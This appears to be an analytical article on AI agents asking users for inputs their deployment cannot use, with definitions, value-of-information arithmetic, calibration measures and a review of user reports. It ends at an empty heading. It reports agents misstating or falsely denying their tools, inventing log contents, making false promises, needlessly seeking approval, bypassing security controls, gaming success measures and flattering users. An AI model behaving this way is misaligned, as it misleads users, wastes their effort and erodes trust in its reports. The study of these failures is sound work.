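# When AI agents ask users for inputs they cannot use

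## What counts as asking for an unusable input

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a user. They regularly stop to ask the user for something, such as a file, an error log, a password or a test result. Most of these requests are sensible, but some are for things the agent has no way of using, and the user often finds this out only after doing the work of supplying them.

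In an invented example, a developer tells a coding agent that a dropdown menu flickers when the mouse passes over it. The agent asks for a short screen recording so it can see the problem. The developer reproduces the bug, records fifteen seconds of it and uploads the file. The agent then says it cannot view video and asks for a description in words.

The agent's request for a fifteen-second recording was natural, and a human colleague might well have made it too. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Add native MP4/video analysis to ChatGPT*, lists hover behaviour, focus changes, flickering and timing among the faults that still screenshots show badly. The request failed because of the software the agent was running in, so this section defines the terms for that software first.

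### Models, agents and deployments

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It receives only what the surrounding software puts into its input, so it cannot see the user's screen or disk directly. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps for a user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as perceiving their environment, making decisions and taking actions. A tool is a function that the software offers the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The model learns of it from a tool description, which states what the tool does and what inputs it accepts.

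The deployment is the model together with the tools, interface, permissions and instructions it runs with. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses "model" for the underlying language model and "assistant" for the deployed system. An affordance is anything the deployment actually lets the agent do, such as read images or run code. Some affordances concern time. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of promises that agents cannot keep, includes whether the agent can act after its turn ends and whether it keeps any memory between sessions. An artifact is anything an agent asks a user to supply, such as a recording or an access right.

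The same model can accept different inputs in different products. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot lets users choose among models from several companies. GitHub's *Copilot Chat users can now use the Vision input in VS Code* (2025) announced image attachments for Copilot's chat in two code editors, but the feature worked only with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A month later, GitHub's *Using vision input in Copilot Chat with Claude and Gemini* (2025) extended it to two Claude and two Gemini models. A developer using Claude Sonnet 3.7 could not show it a screenshot through this feature in March but could in April, because GitHub had changed what Copilot passed to the model. Access also depended on settings. Business customers had image input only if their organisation had turned on a policy for preview features, until GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) announced that it was on for everyone.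 That announcement lists four image formats and PDF as supported file types, but no video formats.

### The definition and its four kinds

A request is unusable if the agent, in its present deployment, could not take in or act on the requested artifact once the user supplied it. This definition applies when the user does exactly what the agent asked, by the routes the product offers, and changes nothing else about the setup. The request is usable if any sequence of steps would then let the agent use the artifact in its work, and unusable otherwise.

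Tang and colleagues apply a test of this kind to promises, which they count as feasible if some path through the agent's tools and runtime carries out the promised act. They point out that the agent's configuration determines the answer at the time the promise is made. The same is true of requests. Someone who knows the deployment can classify a request before the user responds, and whether the user then complies makes no difference. It also doesn't matter if the agent could have used the input in another product. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a paper on models that claim abilities they do not have, would likewise judge such claims against the deployment under evaluation, whatever caused the model to make them.

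A requested input can be unusable in four ways. One is that the agent cannot perceive it, as in the dropdown example, where the file arrives but nothing in the deployment can turn it into something the model can read. This failure can be harder to notice than it was there. Anthropic states in the *Vision* guide for its Claude models that they accept GIF images but that with an animation "only the first frame is used." If an agent relied on this route and asked for an animated GIF of the flicker, the file would upload without an error, but the model would see only a still image of the menu.

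Sometimes the agent cannot receive the artifact because the product has no upload route for it. O'Brien and colleagues found a case in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot whose software passed only text to the model. A user wanted to compare two data files and gave links to them on Google Drive. The assistant asked for the files "as attachments". When the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it was "unable to directly receive or process file uploads". A request to paste the rows into the chat would have been usable, at least for small files. This is a direct instance of the error, but O'Brien and colleagues did not report how often it occurs, because they were labelling users' mistaken assumptions, which they found in 450 conversations, rather than the assistant's requests.

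An input can also get only part of the way to the model. GitHub warns in its developer documentation that its software does not send the model an image it cannot bring within the model's limits. In *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT finding a file's name does not confirm that it retrieved the contents. In *Can't convert an audio file (.m4a) to a transcript*, a post on the community site Skool, a user reports that the assistant invited an audio upload, said the file had landed in its code sandbox, where it could not transcribe it, and asked the user to upload it again as an audio message. The user reports several failed attempts. One post is weak evidence, and it does not show whether the upload option the assistant described existed.

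An agent may also be able to receive and read an artifact but unable to act on it. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the setup phase can reach the network and use the secrets that the user has configured. The software removes those secrets before the agent phase starts, and that phase runs offline by default. Under these defaults, if the agent paused midway to ask the user to add a database password to the environment's settings, it would get neither the password nor the connection it needed to query a live database. Requests for approval are different, because a yes from the user changes what the agent may do next. Codex has a separate policy for when the agent must ask before it uses the network or leaves its sandbox (the restricted area in which its commands run).

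In the last kind, the artifact arrives when the agent is not running or does not remember the request. Many deployed agents run only when the user sends a message. An ordinary "send me the file" still works because sending the file wakes the agent, and for this reason Tang and colleagues treat promises like "once you send the file, I'll review it" separately. Problems arise when the artifact is supposed to arrive by another path or in another conversation. For example, an agent might ask a user to stream a server's error alerts into a shared folder overnight so that it can step in if they increase. If nothing wakes the agent when an alert arrives, the alerts are unusable for that purpose, even though the agent could read the folder the next morning. Similarly, an agent without memory might ask for next week's sales figures in a new chat, where it will not know what question they were meant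 to answer. One WildChat user asked to be reminded of an instruction from an earlier session, and the assistant had to explain that it retained nothing between interactions.

Questions with a time limit are a borderline case of this last kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. By default a question stays open until the user answers, but an optional setting closes it after one, five or ten minutes without input, and the agent then proceeds on its own judgment. If the user answers later, the agent may already have made the decision. It can ask again, however, and it could have used an answer given within the time limit.

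### Behaviour that is easy to confuse with it

- A needless request asks for something the agent could use but could also have obtained or decided itself. A coding agent asks the user to paste a configuration file that sits in the folder it is already working in.
- A useful clarifying question asks for something only the user can supply and the agent can use. "What time should I remind you?" is an example from Tang and colleagues, for an agent that has a reminder tool.
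- With an invented input, the agent makes the artifact up. A WildChat user kept asking to see the contents of a log file at a placeholder path, and after first explaining that it had no such file, the assistant O'Brien and colleagues describe produced made-up contents.
- A false promise concerns an act of the agent's own that it cannot perform, as when another assistant in the same logs told a user that it had set a reminder for a phone call in two days, with no means of setting one.

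An agent can make more than one of these mistakes in a single conversation. It may ask for a video it cannot watch and then describe what the video supposedly shows, which adds an invented input to an unusable request. Needless requests most need to be counted separately, because they look like unusable ones from outside. In both cases, the agent asks and the user does unnecessary work. The remedies differ, however. The agent that asked for the configuration file should have read it itself, while the agent that asked for the recording should have asked for something else, such as the menu's code or a few screenshots.

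### Hard cases

Whether an agent can use an input depends on its deployment, so a list of the inputs its model accepts does not settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for that model, marks video as "not supported" and names text and images as the only inputs, but it also lists a code interpreter and a command shell among the tools the model can use. With a shell and a program that cuts video into stills, the agent in the screen recording example could turn the recording into images and look at those. OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT accepts video files through some upload routes, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* explains that it may use tools to analyse them, though it may not cover the whole video or interpret the sound accurately. Users can also change the deployment. Anthropic's *Jam* describes a connector, an add-on that gives Claude extra tools, including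 one for analysing screen recordings. An agent with that connector can reasonably ask for a recording made with Jam.

Partial access is harder to classify, because a deployment can process a video and still miss what the agent needs from it. According to ConnectOnion's *read_file*, the documentation of a file-reading tool for agents, the tool "reads the audio only" from video, so a silent screen recording yields nothing. An agent limited to the soundtrack could not use a recording of a screen flicker. Gemini models take video directly, but Google says the software extracts one frame per second by default, so a flicker that lasts a tenth of a second has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in an extracted frame. The same recording would work well for checking which page opens after a click. Whether an agent can "take in" an artifact therefore depends on what the agent needs it for, and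 the definition has to include that purpose.

A long document is an easier case. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a maximum input of 922,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and a company's full set of contracts can exceed that, but the agent does not need to hold all of it at once. Nous Research's *Document Extraction* describes converting files to text, which an agent called Hermes reads a page at a time. A request for the contracts is usable if the agent can answer the question by working through them in portions, as it could when searching for one clause. It may not be usable if the question requires comparing every part of the contracts with every other part. Hermes also rejects documents over 50 MB and reads only the text layer of PDFs, so it cannot read pages that are scanned images. Unless it has some other way of reading images, it can usefully ask for a typed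 contract but not a photographed one, even though both files have the same extension.

An agent that cannot run a test itself can almost always use the output if the user runs the test and pastes the result back as text, which every deployment accepts. O'Brien and colleagues describe this happening in WildChat, where the assistant had no tools. One user ran the code it had written and reported the resulting error, but the assistant told the user to check the data when the fault lay in column names it had guessed. Whether a request like this is useful depends on whether the result comes back, and in what form. The user's effort is lost if the agent never asks for the output, or asks for a link to a private results page it cannot open. If the agent had a working shell all along, the request was unnecessary.

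Under the definition, an agent "could" use an input only if its rules allow it. Suppose a company's instructions forbid an agent to use any password that a user types into the chat, and the agent asks for one anyway. The agent can read the password, and it could in principle disobey the instruction. The password still counts as unusable, because the rules are part of the deployment and an agent that follows them can do nothing with it. The request also does more harm than in the other cases, since the user discloses a secret for no benefit. OpenAI advises developers to keep outside credentials away from the agent's environment and, where possible, to use a credential broker, a separate service that adds the secret to approved outgoing requests. An agent in such a deployment never sees the key, but it can usefully ask the user to store one with the broker. The definition says "take in or act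 on" because an agent can use some artifacts without perceiving them.

Finally, the recording may be for someone other than the agent. Playwright's *Video Recording*, part of the documentation of a tool for automating web browsers, recommends video for demonstrations and bug reports. For debugging and analysis, it recommends traces, which log a page's structure, network traffic and console messages. An agent fixing the dropdown menu could reasonably ask for a trace for itself and a video for the colleague who will review the fix. The agent doesn't need to be able to watch the video, provided it tells the user whom the video is for. The definition should therefore cover only artifacts that the agent wants for its own use. Agents often don't say whom an artifact is for, so anyone classifying a request like "could you record the bug?" in a log has to infer it from the rest of the conversation.

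## Theory: what a request implies about the agent's abilities

When the agent in the dropdown example asked for a screen recording, it didn't say whether it could watch one. The developer assumed that it could, as most people would have. Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, explains why people make that assumption, and decision theory shows what the user loses when it is false.

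### The assumptions behind a request

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as promising, warning or requesting. The idea that each kind of speech act has preparatory conditions comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) define these conditions as what must be true for the act to succeed without a defect, and they say that the speaker presupposes them. Someone who makes a promise presupposes that they can do the thing and that it is in the hearer's interest. Someone who makes a request presupposes that the hearer can do what they ask. Searle and Vanderveken point out that performing the act while denying one of its conditions is paradoxical, as in "I promise to drive you to the airport, but I can't drive."

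For the screen recording, this condition requires only that the developer can make and send one, which was true. The false assumption was that the agent could use the recording, and the standard lists of conditions on requests don't include that ability. *Characterizing Indirect Speech Acts*, a 1980 article by Brown that grew out of work on a dialogue program, reports a list by the linguists Gordon and Lakoff. In their list, a sincere speaker wants the action done and believes that the hearer can do it, wants to do it and would not do it unasked. Brown's own list keeps the first two conditions, weakens the third to willingness and replaces the last with an obligation on the hearer's part.

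The missing step comes from the purpose of the request. An agent that says "Send me a recording so I can see the problem" is also offering to look at the recording if the developer sends it. Searle and Vanderveken analyse an offer as a promise that becomes binding once the hearer accepts, and here the developer accepts by sending the file. A promise presupposes that the speaker can do what is promised, so this one presupposes that the agent can look at the recording. The agent doesn't have to state the purpose, because the developer has asked for help with a bug and there is no other obvious reason for the agent to request the file. The implication disappears when the agent gives a different reason, such as that the recording is for the colleague who will review the fix.

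*Linguistic Acts* (Alston, 1964) offers a practical test of what a request implies. In Alston's example, a speaker who asks someone to open a door takes responsibility for four conditions: there is a door that the context picks out, it is shut, the hearer can open it, and the speaker has an interest in getting it open. Taking responsibility for a condition means accepting that a complaint about it would be relevant. "The door is already open" is a relevant complaint, while "I can't stand your accent" is not. By this test, when the agent asks for the recording, it takes responsibility for being able to use it. If the developer replies "But you can't watch video", the agent has to show that it can or concede that something was wrong with the request. The complaint comes closest to Alston's fourth condition, because an agent that cannot watch a recording has no interest in getting one for its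 own use.

Brown also distinguishes two ways a plan can be unready. An unmet prerequisite adds a step to the plan, while an unmet precondition usually rules the plan out. Suppose the agent has a command shell but lacks the program that cuts video into stills. If its rules let it install the program, installing it is one more step, and the agent can reasonably ask for the recording. If the agent has no way to convert video into something its model can read, it should drop the plan and ask for something else.

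### When an answer is worth its cost

A usable request can still be a bad one if it costs the user more than the answer is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer, and later Howard, developed the concept of the value of information for such choices in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Their agent holds a set of probabilities *b* over the things the user might want (*θ*), and a number *U*(*θ*, *a*) describes how well each action *a* would serve each of them. If the agent acts at once, it picks the action with the best average result:

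V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it asks first, each possible answer *y* would lead it to revised probabilities *b_y*, and it would then pick the best action under those. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent subtracts a penalty for the user's time and effort from the value of each question. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a positive net value.

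Now suppose the agent gets the same error message whatever the recording shows. The message gives it no reason to revise its probabilities, so b_y equals b, the two terms cancel, and the value of the question is zero, which leaves only its cost. The same holds if several messages could arrive, as long as their probabilities do not depend on what is in the recording. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, states more generally that an answer's value as information cannot be positive if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the value of its later actions. The mention of permissions covers requests for approval.

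In practice, an input the agent cannot use usually still has some value. When a developer uploads a recording of a bug, the agent learns from the upload alone that the bug can be reproduced, though it could have learned this by asking "Does it happen every time?"

Dong and colleagues have the model estimate how the user would reply, and they restrict their agent to yes-no and multiple-choice questions, so every answer arrives in a form the agent can read. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) contains a similar calculation, which samples a possible intention, simulates the user's answer and updates the agent's beliefs. Neither calculation has a term for an answer that the agent cannot use. To account for requests for unusable inputs, the formula also needs *q*, the chance that the agent can use the artifact when it arrives.

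Here is the dropdown example with invented numbers. A fix is worth 1. The agent has a 0.4 chance of fixing the bug without help and a 0.8 chance with a video it can use. Making the video costs the developer 0.1, a tenth of the value of a fix. The net value of asking is then

q × (0.8 − 0.4) − 0.1 = 0.4q − 0.1

and asking breaks even at q = 0.25. An agent that puts q at 0.9 expects to gain 0.26. If the deployment cannot process video at all, q is really zero and the result is a loss of 0.1. The agent could have asked for a written description instead. If that raises the chance of a fix to 0.6 and costs the developer 0.05, it is worth 0.15.

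| What the agent does | Chance of a fix | Cost to the user | Net gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for a video, as it expects (q = 0.9) | 0.76 | 0.10 | +0.26 |
| Asks for a video, as things are (q = 0) | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Asks for a written description | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| Asks for a video, fails, then asks for a description | 0.60 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

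The break-even point of 0.25 applies when the only alternative to requesting the video is doing nothing. Since a description is also available, the video is the better single request only if q is above 0.625. If the agent can ask for a description after the video fails, it should ask for the video first whenever q is above 0.4. This assumes the developer is still willing to help after the first attempt, which some users won't be.

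In real deployments, q can fall between 0 and 1. For example, sampling one frame per second catches the brief flicker about one time in ten. With q = 0.1, asking for a recording of a single flicker loses 0.06. If the developer makes the menu flicker three separate times in the same recording, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 0.27, just enough to break even. A good request from such an agent would therefore specify how to make the recording.

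Higher stakes can also justify requests that are less likely to help. Dong and colleagues gave their agent 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, with the same cost per question, and it kept asking for longer in the medical task. If the dropdown fix were worth 10 and the recording still cost 0.1, the break-even point would fall to 0.025, so the request would be worth making even with a small chance of success. If q is zero, the request isn't justified however high the stakes are.

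The rule is only as good as the estimates it uses. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, which mixed the animal and medical tasks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, their agent scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best hand-tuned alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, their agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0. With accurate estimates, an agent following the rule should not score lower on average than one that never asks, so this agent probably overestimated the value of its questions. Overestimating q causes the same kind of loss.

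### Measuring the agent's confidence

The agent's estimate of q depends on its self-model, meaning whatever in the model determines what it says and assumes about its own abilities. The term does not imply consciousness. Researchers use three measures to compare such estimates with what happens.

Calibration means that a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, if an agent requests inputs with 0.9 confidence that it can use them, 90% of those inputs should turn out usable. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

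Suppose an agent requests 40 logs and 10 videos, each with an implied confidence of 0.9, and it can use all of the logs but none of the videos. It can use 80% of the inputs overall, so it is overconfident by only 0.1 on average, even though it is overconfident by 0.9 on the videos. On the logs, it is underconfident by 0.1. Its Brier score is (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.17.

Correcting the agent's average confidence would hardly help. If it lowered its confidence to 0.8 for every request, it would match the overall rate exactly, but its Brier score would improve only to 0.16. It would also keep asking for videos, because 0.8 is still far above the break-even point of 0.25. The table compares this agent with two that distinguish logs from videos, assuming for simplicity that every request has the same break-even point.

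| Confidence on logs | Confidence on videos | Overall gap | Brier score | Does it ask for videos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.04 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.0025 | No |

The agent in the third row discriminates perfectly, giving every log a higher probability than every video, but it still wastes the user's time. Only the last agent changes its behaviour, although its overall gap is not the smallest. The outcome for the user depends on whether the probability for each kind of artifact is on the correct side of the break-even point. A study that reports only an average over all requests could therefore miss the problem.

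Records of requests also omit the inputs an agent could have used but never asked for. The last agent never asks for a video, so its log contains no video requests, and nobody would notice if its deployment later gained the ability to read videos. Tang, Cao and colleagues call this selective feedback: a system observes the results of its interventions but not what would have happened if it had intervened when it kept silent. A count of unusable requests can therefore fall because an agent has become more accurate or because it asks for less.

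### One response or a lasting ability

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two kinds of calibration therefore differ. Response calibration compares a probability with whether a particular answer was right. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on that question, which is the share of correct answers it would give over endless attempts.

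If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has zero error as an estimate of the model's capability. Scored against single answers, the same forecast has an average squared error of 0.21, because each answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two scores is always the variance of correctness, which here is 0.7 × 0.3.

The researchers estimated expected accuracy by sampling 100 answers per question from three open models on seven sets of questions. Many of the questions a model got wrong in a single sample were ones it often got right. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer each question correctly, and the accuracy of these estimates varied widely. On the MATH problems, gpt-oss-20b had a Brier score of 0.019. On hard factual questions from SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B scored 0.47, which is worse than the 0.31 expected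 from picking probabilities at random. After the researchers adjusted Qwen's estimates using questions with known results, its score improved to 0.03. The models' stated confidence evidently needed far more correction in some subjects than in others.

Yang and colleagues studied question answering, but a request for a file is closer to their second kind of forecast. The agent makes it before the artifact exists, and the user cares whether the deployment can handle that sort of input for that purpose. The distinction doesn't matter for a video in a deployment that cannot read video. The chance of success is always zero, so outcomes don't vary and a forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.81 on either measure. The distinction does matter for the flicker that the software catches one time in ten. A forecast of 0.1 is exactly right about the capability, even when the flicker happens to show up in a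 frame. The randomness here comes from the timing of the frames rather than from the model's text, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Is an unusable request a calibration failure?

There are four reasons to hesitate before calling unusable requests a calibration failure, even though the agent acts as if it had an ability it lacks.

The 0.9 in the examples is an assumption, because an agent that asks for a recording doesn't state its probability of being able to watch it. But if the agent weighed effort as in the dropdown example, it would ask for a video only if it put q above 0.25, or above 0.4 if it had also considered a description. If the agent can use some kind of requested input less often than the relevant threshold, it was overconfident about those requests, whatever its exact estimate was. This inference assumes that the agent gave the user's effort its proper weight. An agent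 that gave no weight to the user's time might ask for a video at q = 0.05, and its estimate could be quite accurate. To tell overconfidence from indifference, researchers need to get a probability from the model. Yang and colleagues either prompted the model for a number or asked it a yes-or-no question about whether it could succeed and measured the probability it assigned to "Yes". Either method would work for requests, though the number a model gives when asked may not be the one that influenced its behaviour.

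Calibration is ordinarily measured over many forecasts, so a single complaint from a user cannot establish that an agent is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, and the developer's wasted recording could have been that one time. Capability calibration, however, compares the agent's confidence on each question with its success rate over repeated attempts at that same task. If a deployment has no way to read video, its success rate at using a video of a flicker is zero, and a confidence of 0.9 is wrong by 0.9. Finding the rate takes either repeated trials or good knowledge of the deployment, and for many inputs the documentation is enough.

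A deployment either accepts video or it doesn't, but an agent can still be uncertain which is true, just as a person can put odds on a coin that has already landed. Suppose a model runs in many products, 30% of which can process video, and it has no information about which product it is in. It should set q to 0.3. With the numbers from the dropdown example, it would then ask for a written description and gain 0.15. If it could first check its tool descriptions, it would ask for a video where that works and a description where it doesn't, and its expected gain would rise to 0.195. An agent that doesn't know whether its deployment accepts video therefore makes the bad request only if it is also confident that video will work and skips the check.

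The objection still helps in assigning blame and choosing a remedy. Alston observes that a speaker can ask for an already open door to be opened because they carelessly failed to look, or because they had every reason to think it was shut and someone had opened it without their knowledge. An agent resembles the careless speaker if its instructions say it accepts only text and images and it asks for a video anyway. If the product advertises video but its software silently discards the file, the agent could not have known, and the developers should fix the product or tell the model that it discards video. The WildChat assistant that asked for attachments looks more like the careless case, because it stated the relevant fact one turn after it was needed. However, the user's follow-up question may have prompted that answer, and one conversation can't show how common this is.

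The most serious doubt is whether the agent makes any prediction at all. People who give technical support often ask for screenshots and recordings, and a model trained on their conversations may have learned to ask for them at the same points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes uttering words from performing a speech act, and gives the example of a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and so promises nothing. Similarly, a request made out of habit might express no estimate of q. It might also serve a social purpose, since Tang, Cao and colleagues allow that a question can be worth asking for politeness or for the relationship, apart from any information it brings.

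The request is still harmful, because the developer is awake, takes it seriously and does the work. Searle and Vanderveken insist that preparatory conditions are states of affairs in the world and need not be anything in the speaker's mind, so the request is defective whether or not the agent had any belief about video. The developer has lost 0.1 in either case. A polite phrase would have had the same social effect with a much smaller loss to the developer.

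The doubt counts against calibration failure as an explanation of why agents make such requests, so "unusable request" is the better name for the behaviour, and miscalibration is one hypothesis about its cause. Researchers can test this hypothesis by asking the model, in the same deployment, how likely it is that it can use a video. If it gives a high probability, it is wrong about its own abilities. If it gives a probability near zero and requests the video anyway, the request did not come from that estimate, and training the model to state more accurate probabilities may not change what it requests.

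## User reports: agents that misstate what they can use

Many users describe their experiences with agents on public forums. These accounts come from real work with real products, so they are a good way to learn what goes wrong, but they are much less useful for learning how often it happens.

### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

In a Microsoft Research study, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect or want, even if the task eventually succeeds. They excluded general complaints, service outages and cases where the agent wasn't good enough at the task.

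The first author read posts from each community until 15 described a failure, and the team drafted a list of categories from these 120 posts. The team then had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, search increasingly large samples, up to a tenth of all the posts, for failures missing from the list. The researchers reviewed the model's suggestions by hand and added six categories. The final taxonomy, called MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

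GPT-5.1 then classified every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, under 3% of the total. To check its accuracy, two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. Averaged over the categories, 95% of the failures it reported were also in the researchers' agreed labels, and it found 66% of the failures in those labels. It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because the team picked only 25 of the 95 posts at random and took the rest from posts GPT-5.1 had already tagged.

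Two of the 23 categories are close to requests for inputs the agent cannot use, though none covers them exactly. "Tooling misrepresentation", where an agent misstates which tools or capabilities it has, accounts for 204 instances, or 3.1%. "Over-escalation", where an agent asks for permission, input or confirmation when it should have gone ahead, accounts for 81, or 1.2%.

An agent can misstate its tools without asking the user for anything, so the first category covers more than requests for unusable inputs. The second is closer to needless requests. In one example from Mittal and colleagues, a coding agent kept presenting plans for approval although it had the files and the user's permission to edit them. The classifier might have put a post about a wasted screen recording under tooling misrepresentation, or dropped it as a product fault, since its instructions excluded bugs and connectivity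 problems that did not involve the agent's decisions. The 3.1% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of requests for unusable inputs.

Reddit users complain more about agents failing to ask questions than about agents asking unnecessary ones. The classifier found more than three times as many instances of agents taking consequential steps without asking (276) as of over-escalation. Making agents ask less in general could worsen the failure to ask.

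### False denials

Agents also deny abilities they have. In one account that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, an agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. Their definition of tooling misrepresentation covers both false denials and false claims, and the 3.1% figure counts them together.

In another example, an assistant connected to a user's calendar said it could view events but not create them. It repeated this after the user pointed out that the assistant had booked meetings before, then created the event a few messages later. GPT-5.1 wrote this scenario from real posts for a survey.

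In the value-of-information calculation, an agent that denies an ability it has sets *q*, the probability that it can use an input, too low. If it wrongly assumes that it can't read images, it will ask the user to describe a screenshot in words, even though sharing the screenshot would be quicker and more accurate. Training agents to be more modest about their abilities could reduce requests for inputs they can't use but make this mistake more common.

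A related category, "environment misrepresentation", covers false statements about the files and services an agent works with, and accounts for 213 instances (3.2%). In the example given, a user had put a research paper in the project folder, but the agent said it could see no PDF there and would have to search the web. If it had asked the user for the paper instead, the request would have been unnecessary.

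### How users rate these failures

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, most of whom used agents at least daily. Each participant read a description and a short scenario for five of the categories. For each one, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice, both from 1 to 5. Each category received 14 to 17 sets of ratings.

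Participants rated the two closest categories just below "slightly serious" (a score of 2), with averages of 1.83 for tooling misrepresentation and 1.93 for over-escalation. Bypassing security controls averaged 4.24. Across all 23 categories, participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, on a scale from −1 to 1). This suggests that the two milder categories are fairly easy to notice, though either could be an exception.

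Users can give a failure a low severity rating even when it wasted their work. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and still called the failure slightly serious. People who had experienced a failure also rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who had not but thought it plausible. The calendar scenario wastes only a few messages, while a request for an input the agent can't use can waste the time a user spends reproducing and recording a bug. People might therefore rate a request that wasted their work as more serious than 1.83.

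Survey participants also described what they did, or would do, in response. For misrepresentation failures, they tended to say they would check the agent's output themselves. Checking is of limited help when an agent requests an input it can't use, because the user does the work of providing it before there is any output to check.

### Why the shares are not rates

Cases in which an agent misstated its tools made up 3.1% of the failures that the classifier found in posts, not 3.1% of all tasks, sessions or requests. Nobody counted how often agents described their tools correctly, and people are more likely to post about something surprising or damaging than about a routine annoyance.

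Mittal and colleagues tested whether Reddit frequency at least ranks the failures correctly. They compared each category's place in the Reddit data with the share of survey participants who had experienced it, and the rank correlation was 0.031, which is practically zero. The mismatch is large for some categories:

| Category | Share of Reddit instances | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
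| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Exposure of private information makes up a larger share of the Reddit instances than excessive flattery, but 1 in 14 survey participants had experienced such exposure, compared with 13 in 16 for flattery. Each survey figure comes from at most 17 people, and the noise in such small samples tends to weaken a correlation, but it can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

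Participants' memories were also a poor guide. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned flattery. If users see a wasted upload as a similarly minor irritation, they may leave it out of their complaints too.

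The survey is closer to real experience, but it doesn't provide a failure rate either. It measures how many people have ever encountered a failure, so a fault that affects everyone once a year would rank higher than one that affects half of them every day.

Little published research fills the gap. Mittal and colleagues searched for papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar work on each category and found 214 items. Only 20 dealt with agents acting for a user whose expectations mattered to the result. The work they found on misrepresentation scored models' outputs without involving a user. They acknowledge that their search will have missed some items.

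### Individual cases

In the two clearest individual cases, both described earlier, a WildChat assistant asked for attachments it could not receive, and another assistant invited a user to send an audio file it could not transcribe. The WildChat log is the stronger evidence because it preserves the assistant's own words. Several press reports describe a related problem, in which an assistant tells users to do something that cannot help them.

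ZDNET's *OpenAI’s personal assist bot has no thought how ChatGPT works* (the odd wording of the title comes from a repost) describes a 2025 exchange with OpenAI's own support bot. When the reporter, Tiernan Ray, had a problem with ChatGPT, the bot recommended a bug-report feature that did not exist in the app. Ray then wrote to OpenAI's support address, and the automated replies repeated the advice, adding that such a report would help developers get logs. The bot later gave better answers. The case shows that a company's support software can be wrong about the company's own product and can repeat the error. This was not an unusable request as defined here, because the report was meant for OpenAI's developers, but a user who followed the advice would have wasted effort in the same way.

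Some users follow such advice. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) reports that 404 Media, a technology news outlet, received dozens of apparently AI-generated messages over several months. Its staff reviewed a few of the conversations behind these messages and found that ChatGPT had suggested contacting the outlet for help with technical problems. The outlet did not estimate how often this happens.

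*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a third case, a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to stronger models but had not done so in that conversation. The user could not have learned this from the conversation. Reports of unusable requests have the same problem, because a user whose upload fails often can't tell whether the agent was wrong about its abilities or the product lost the file.

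### Agents whose setup the researchers knew

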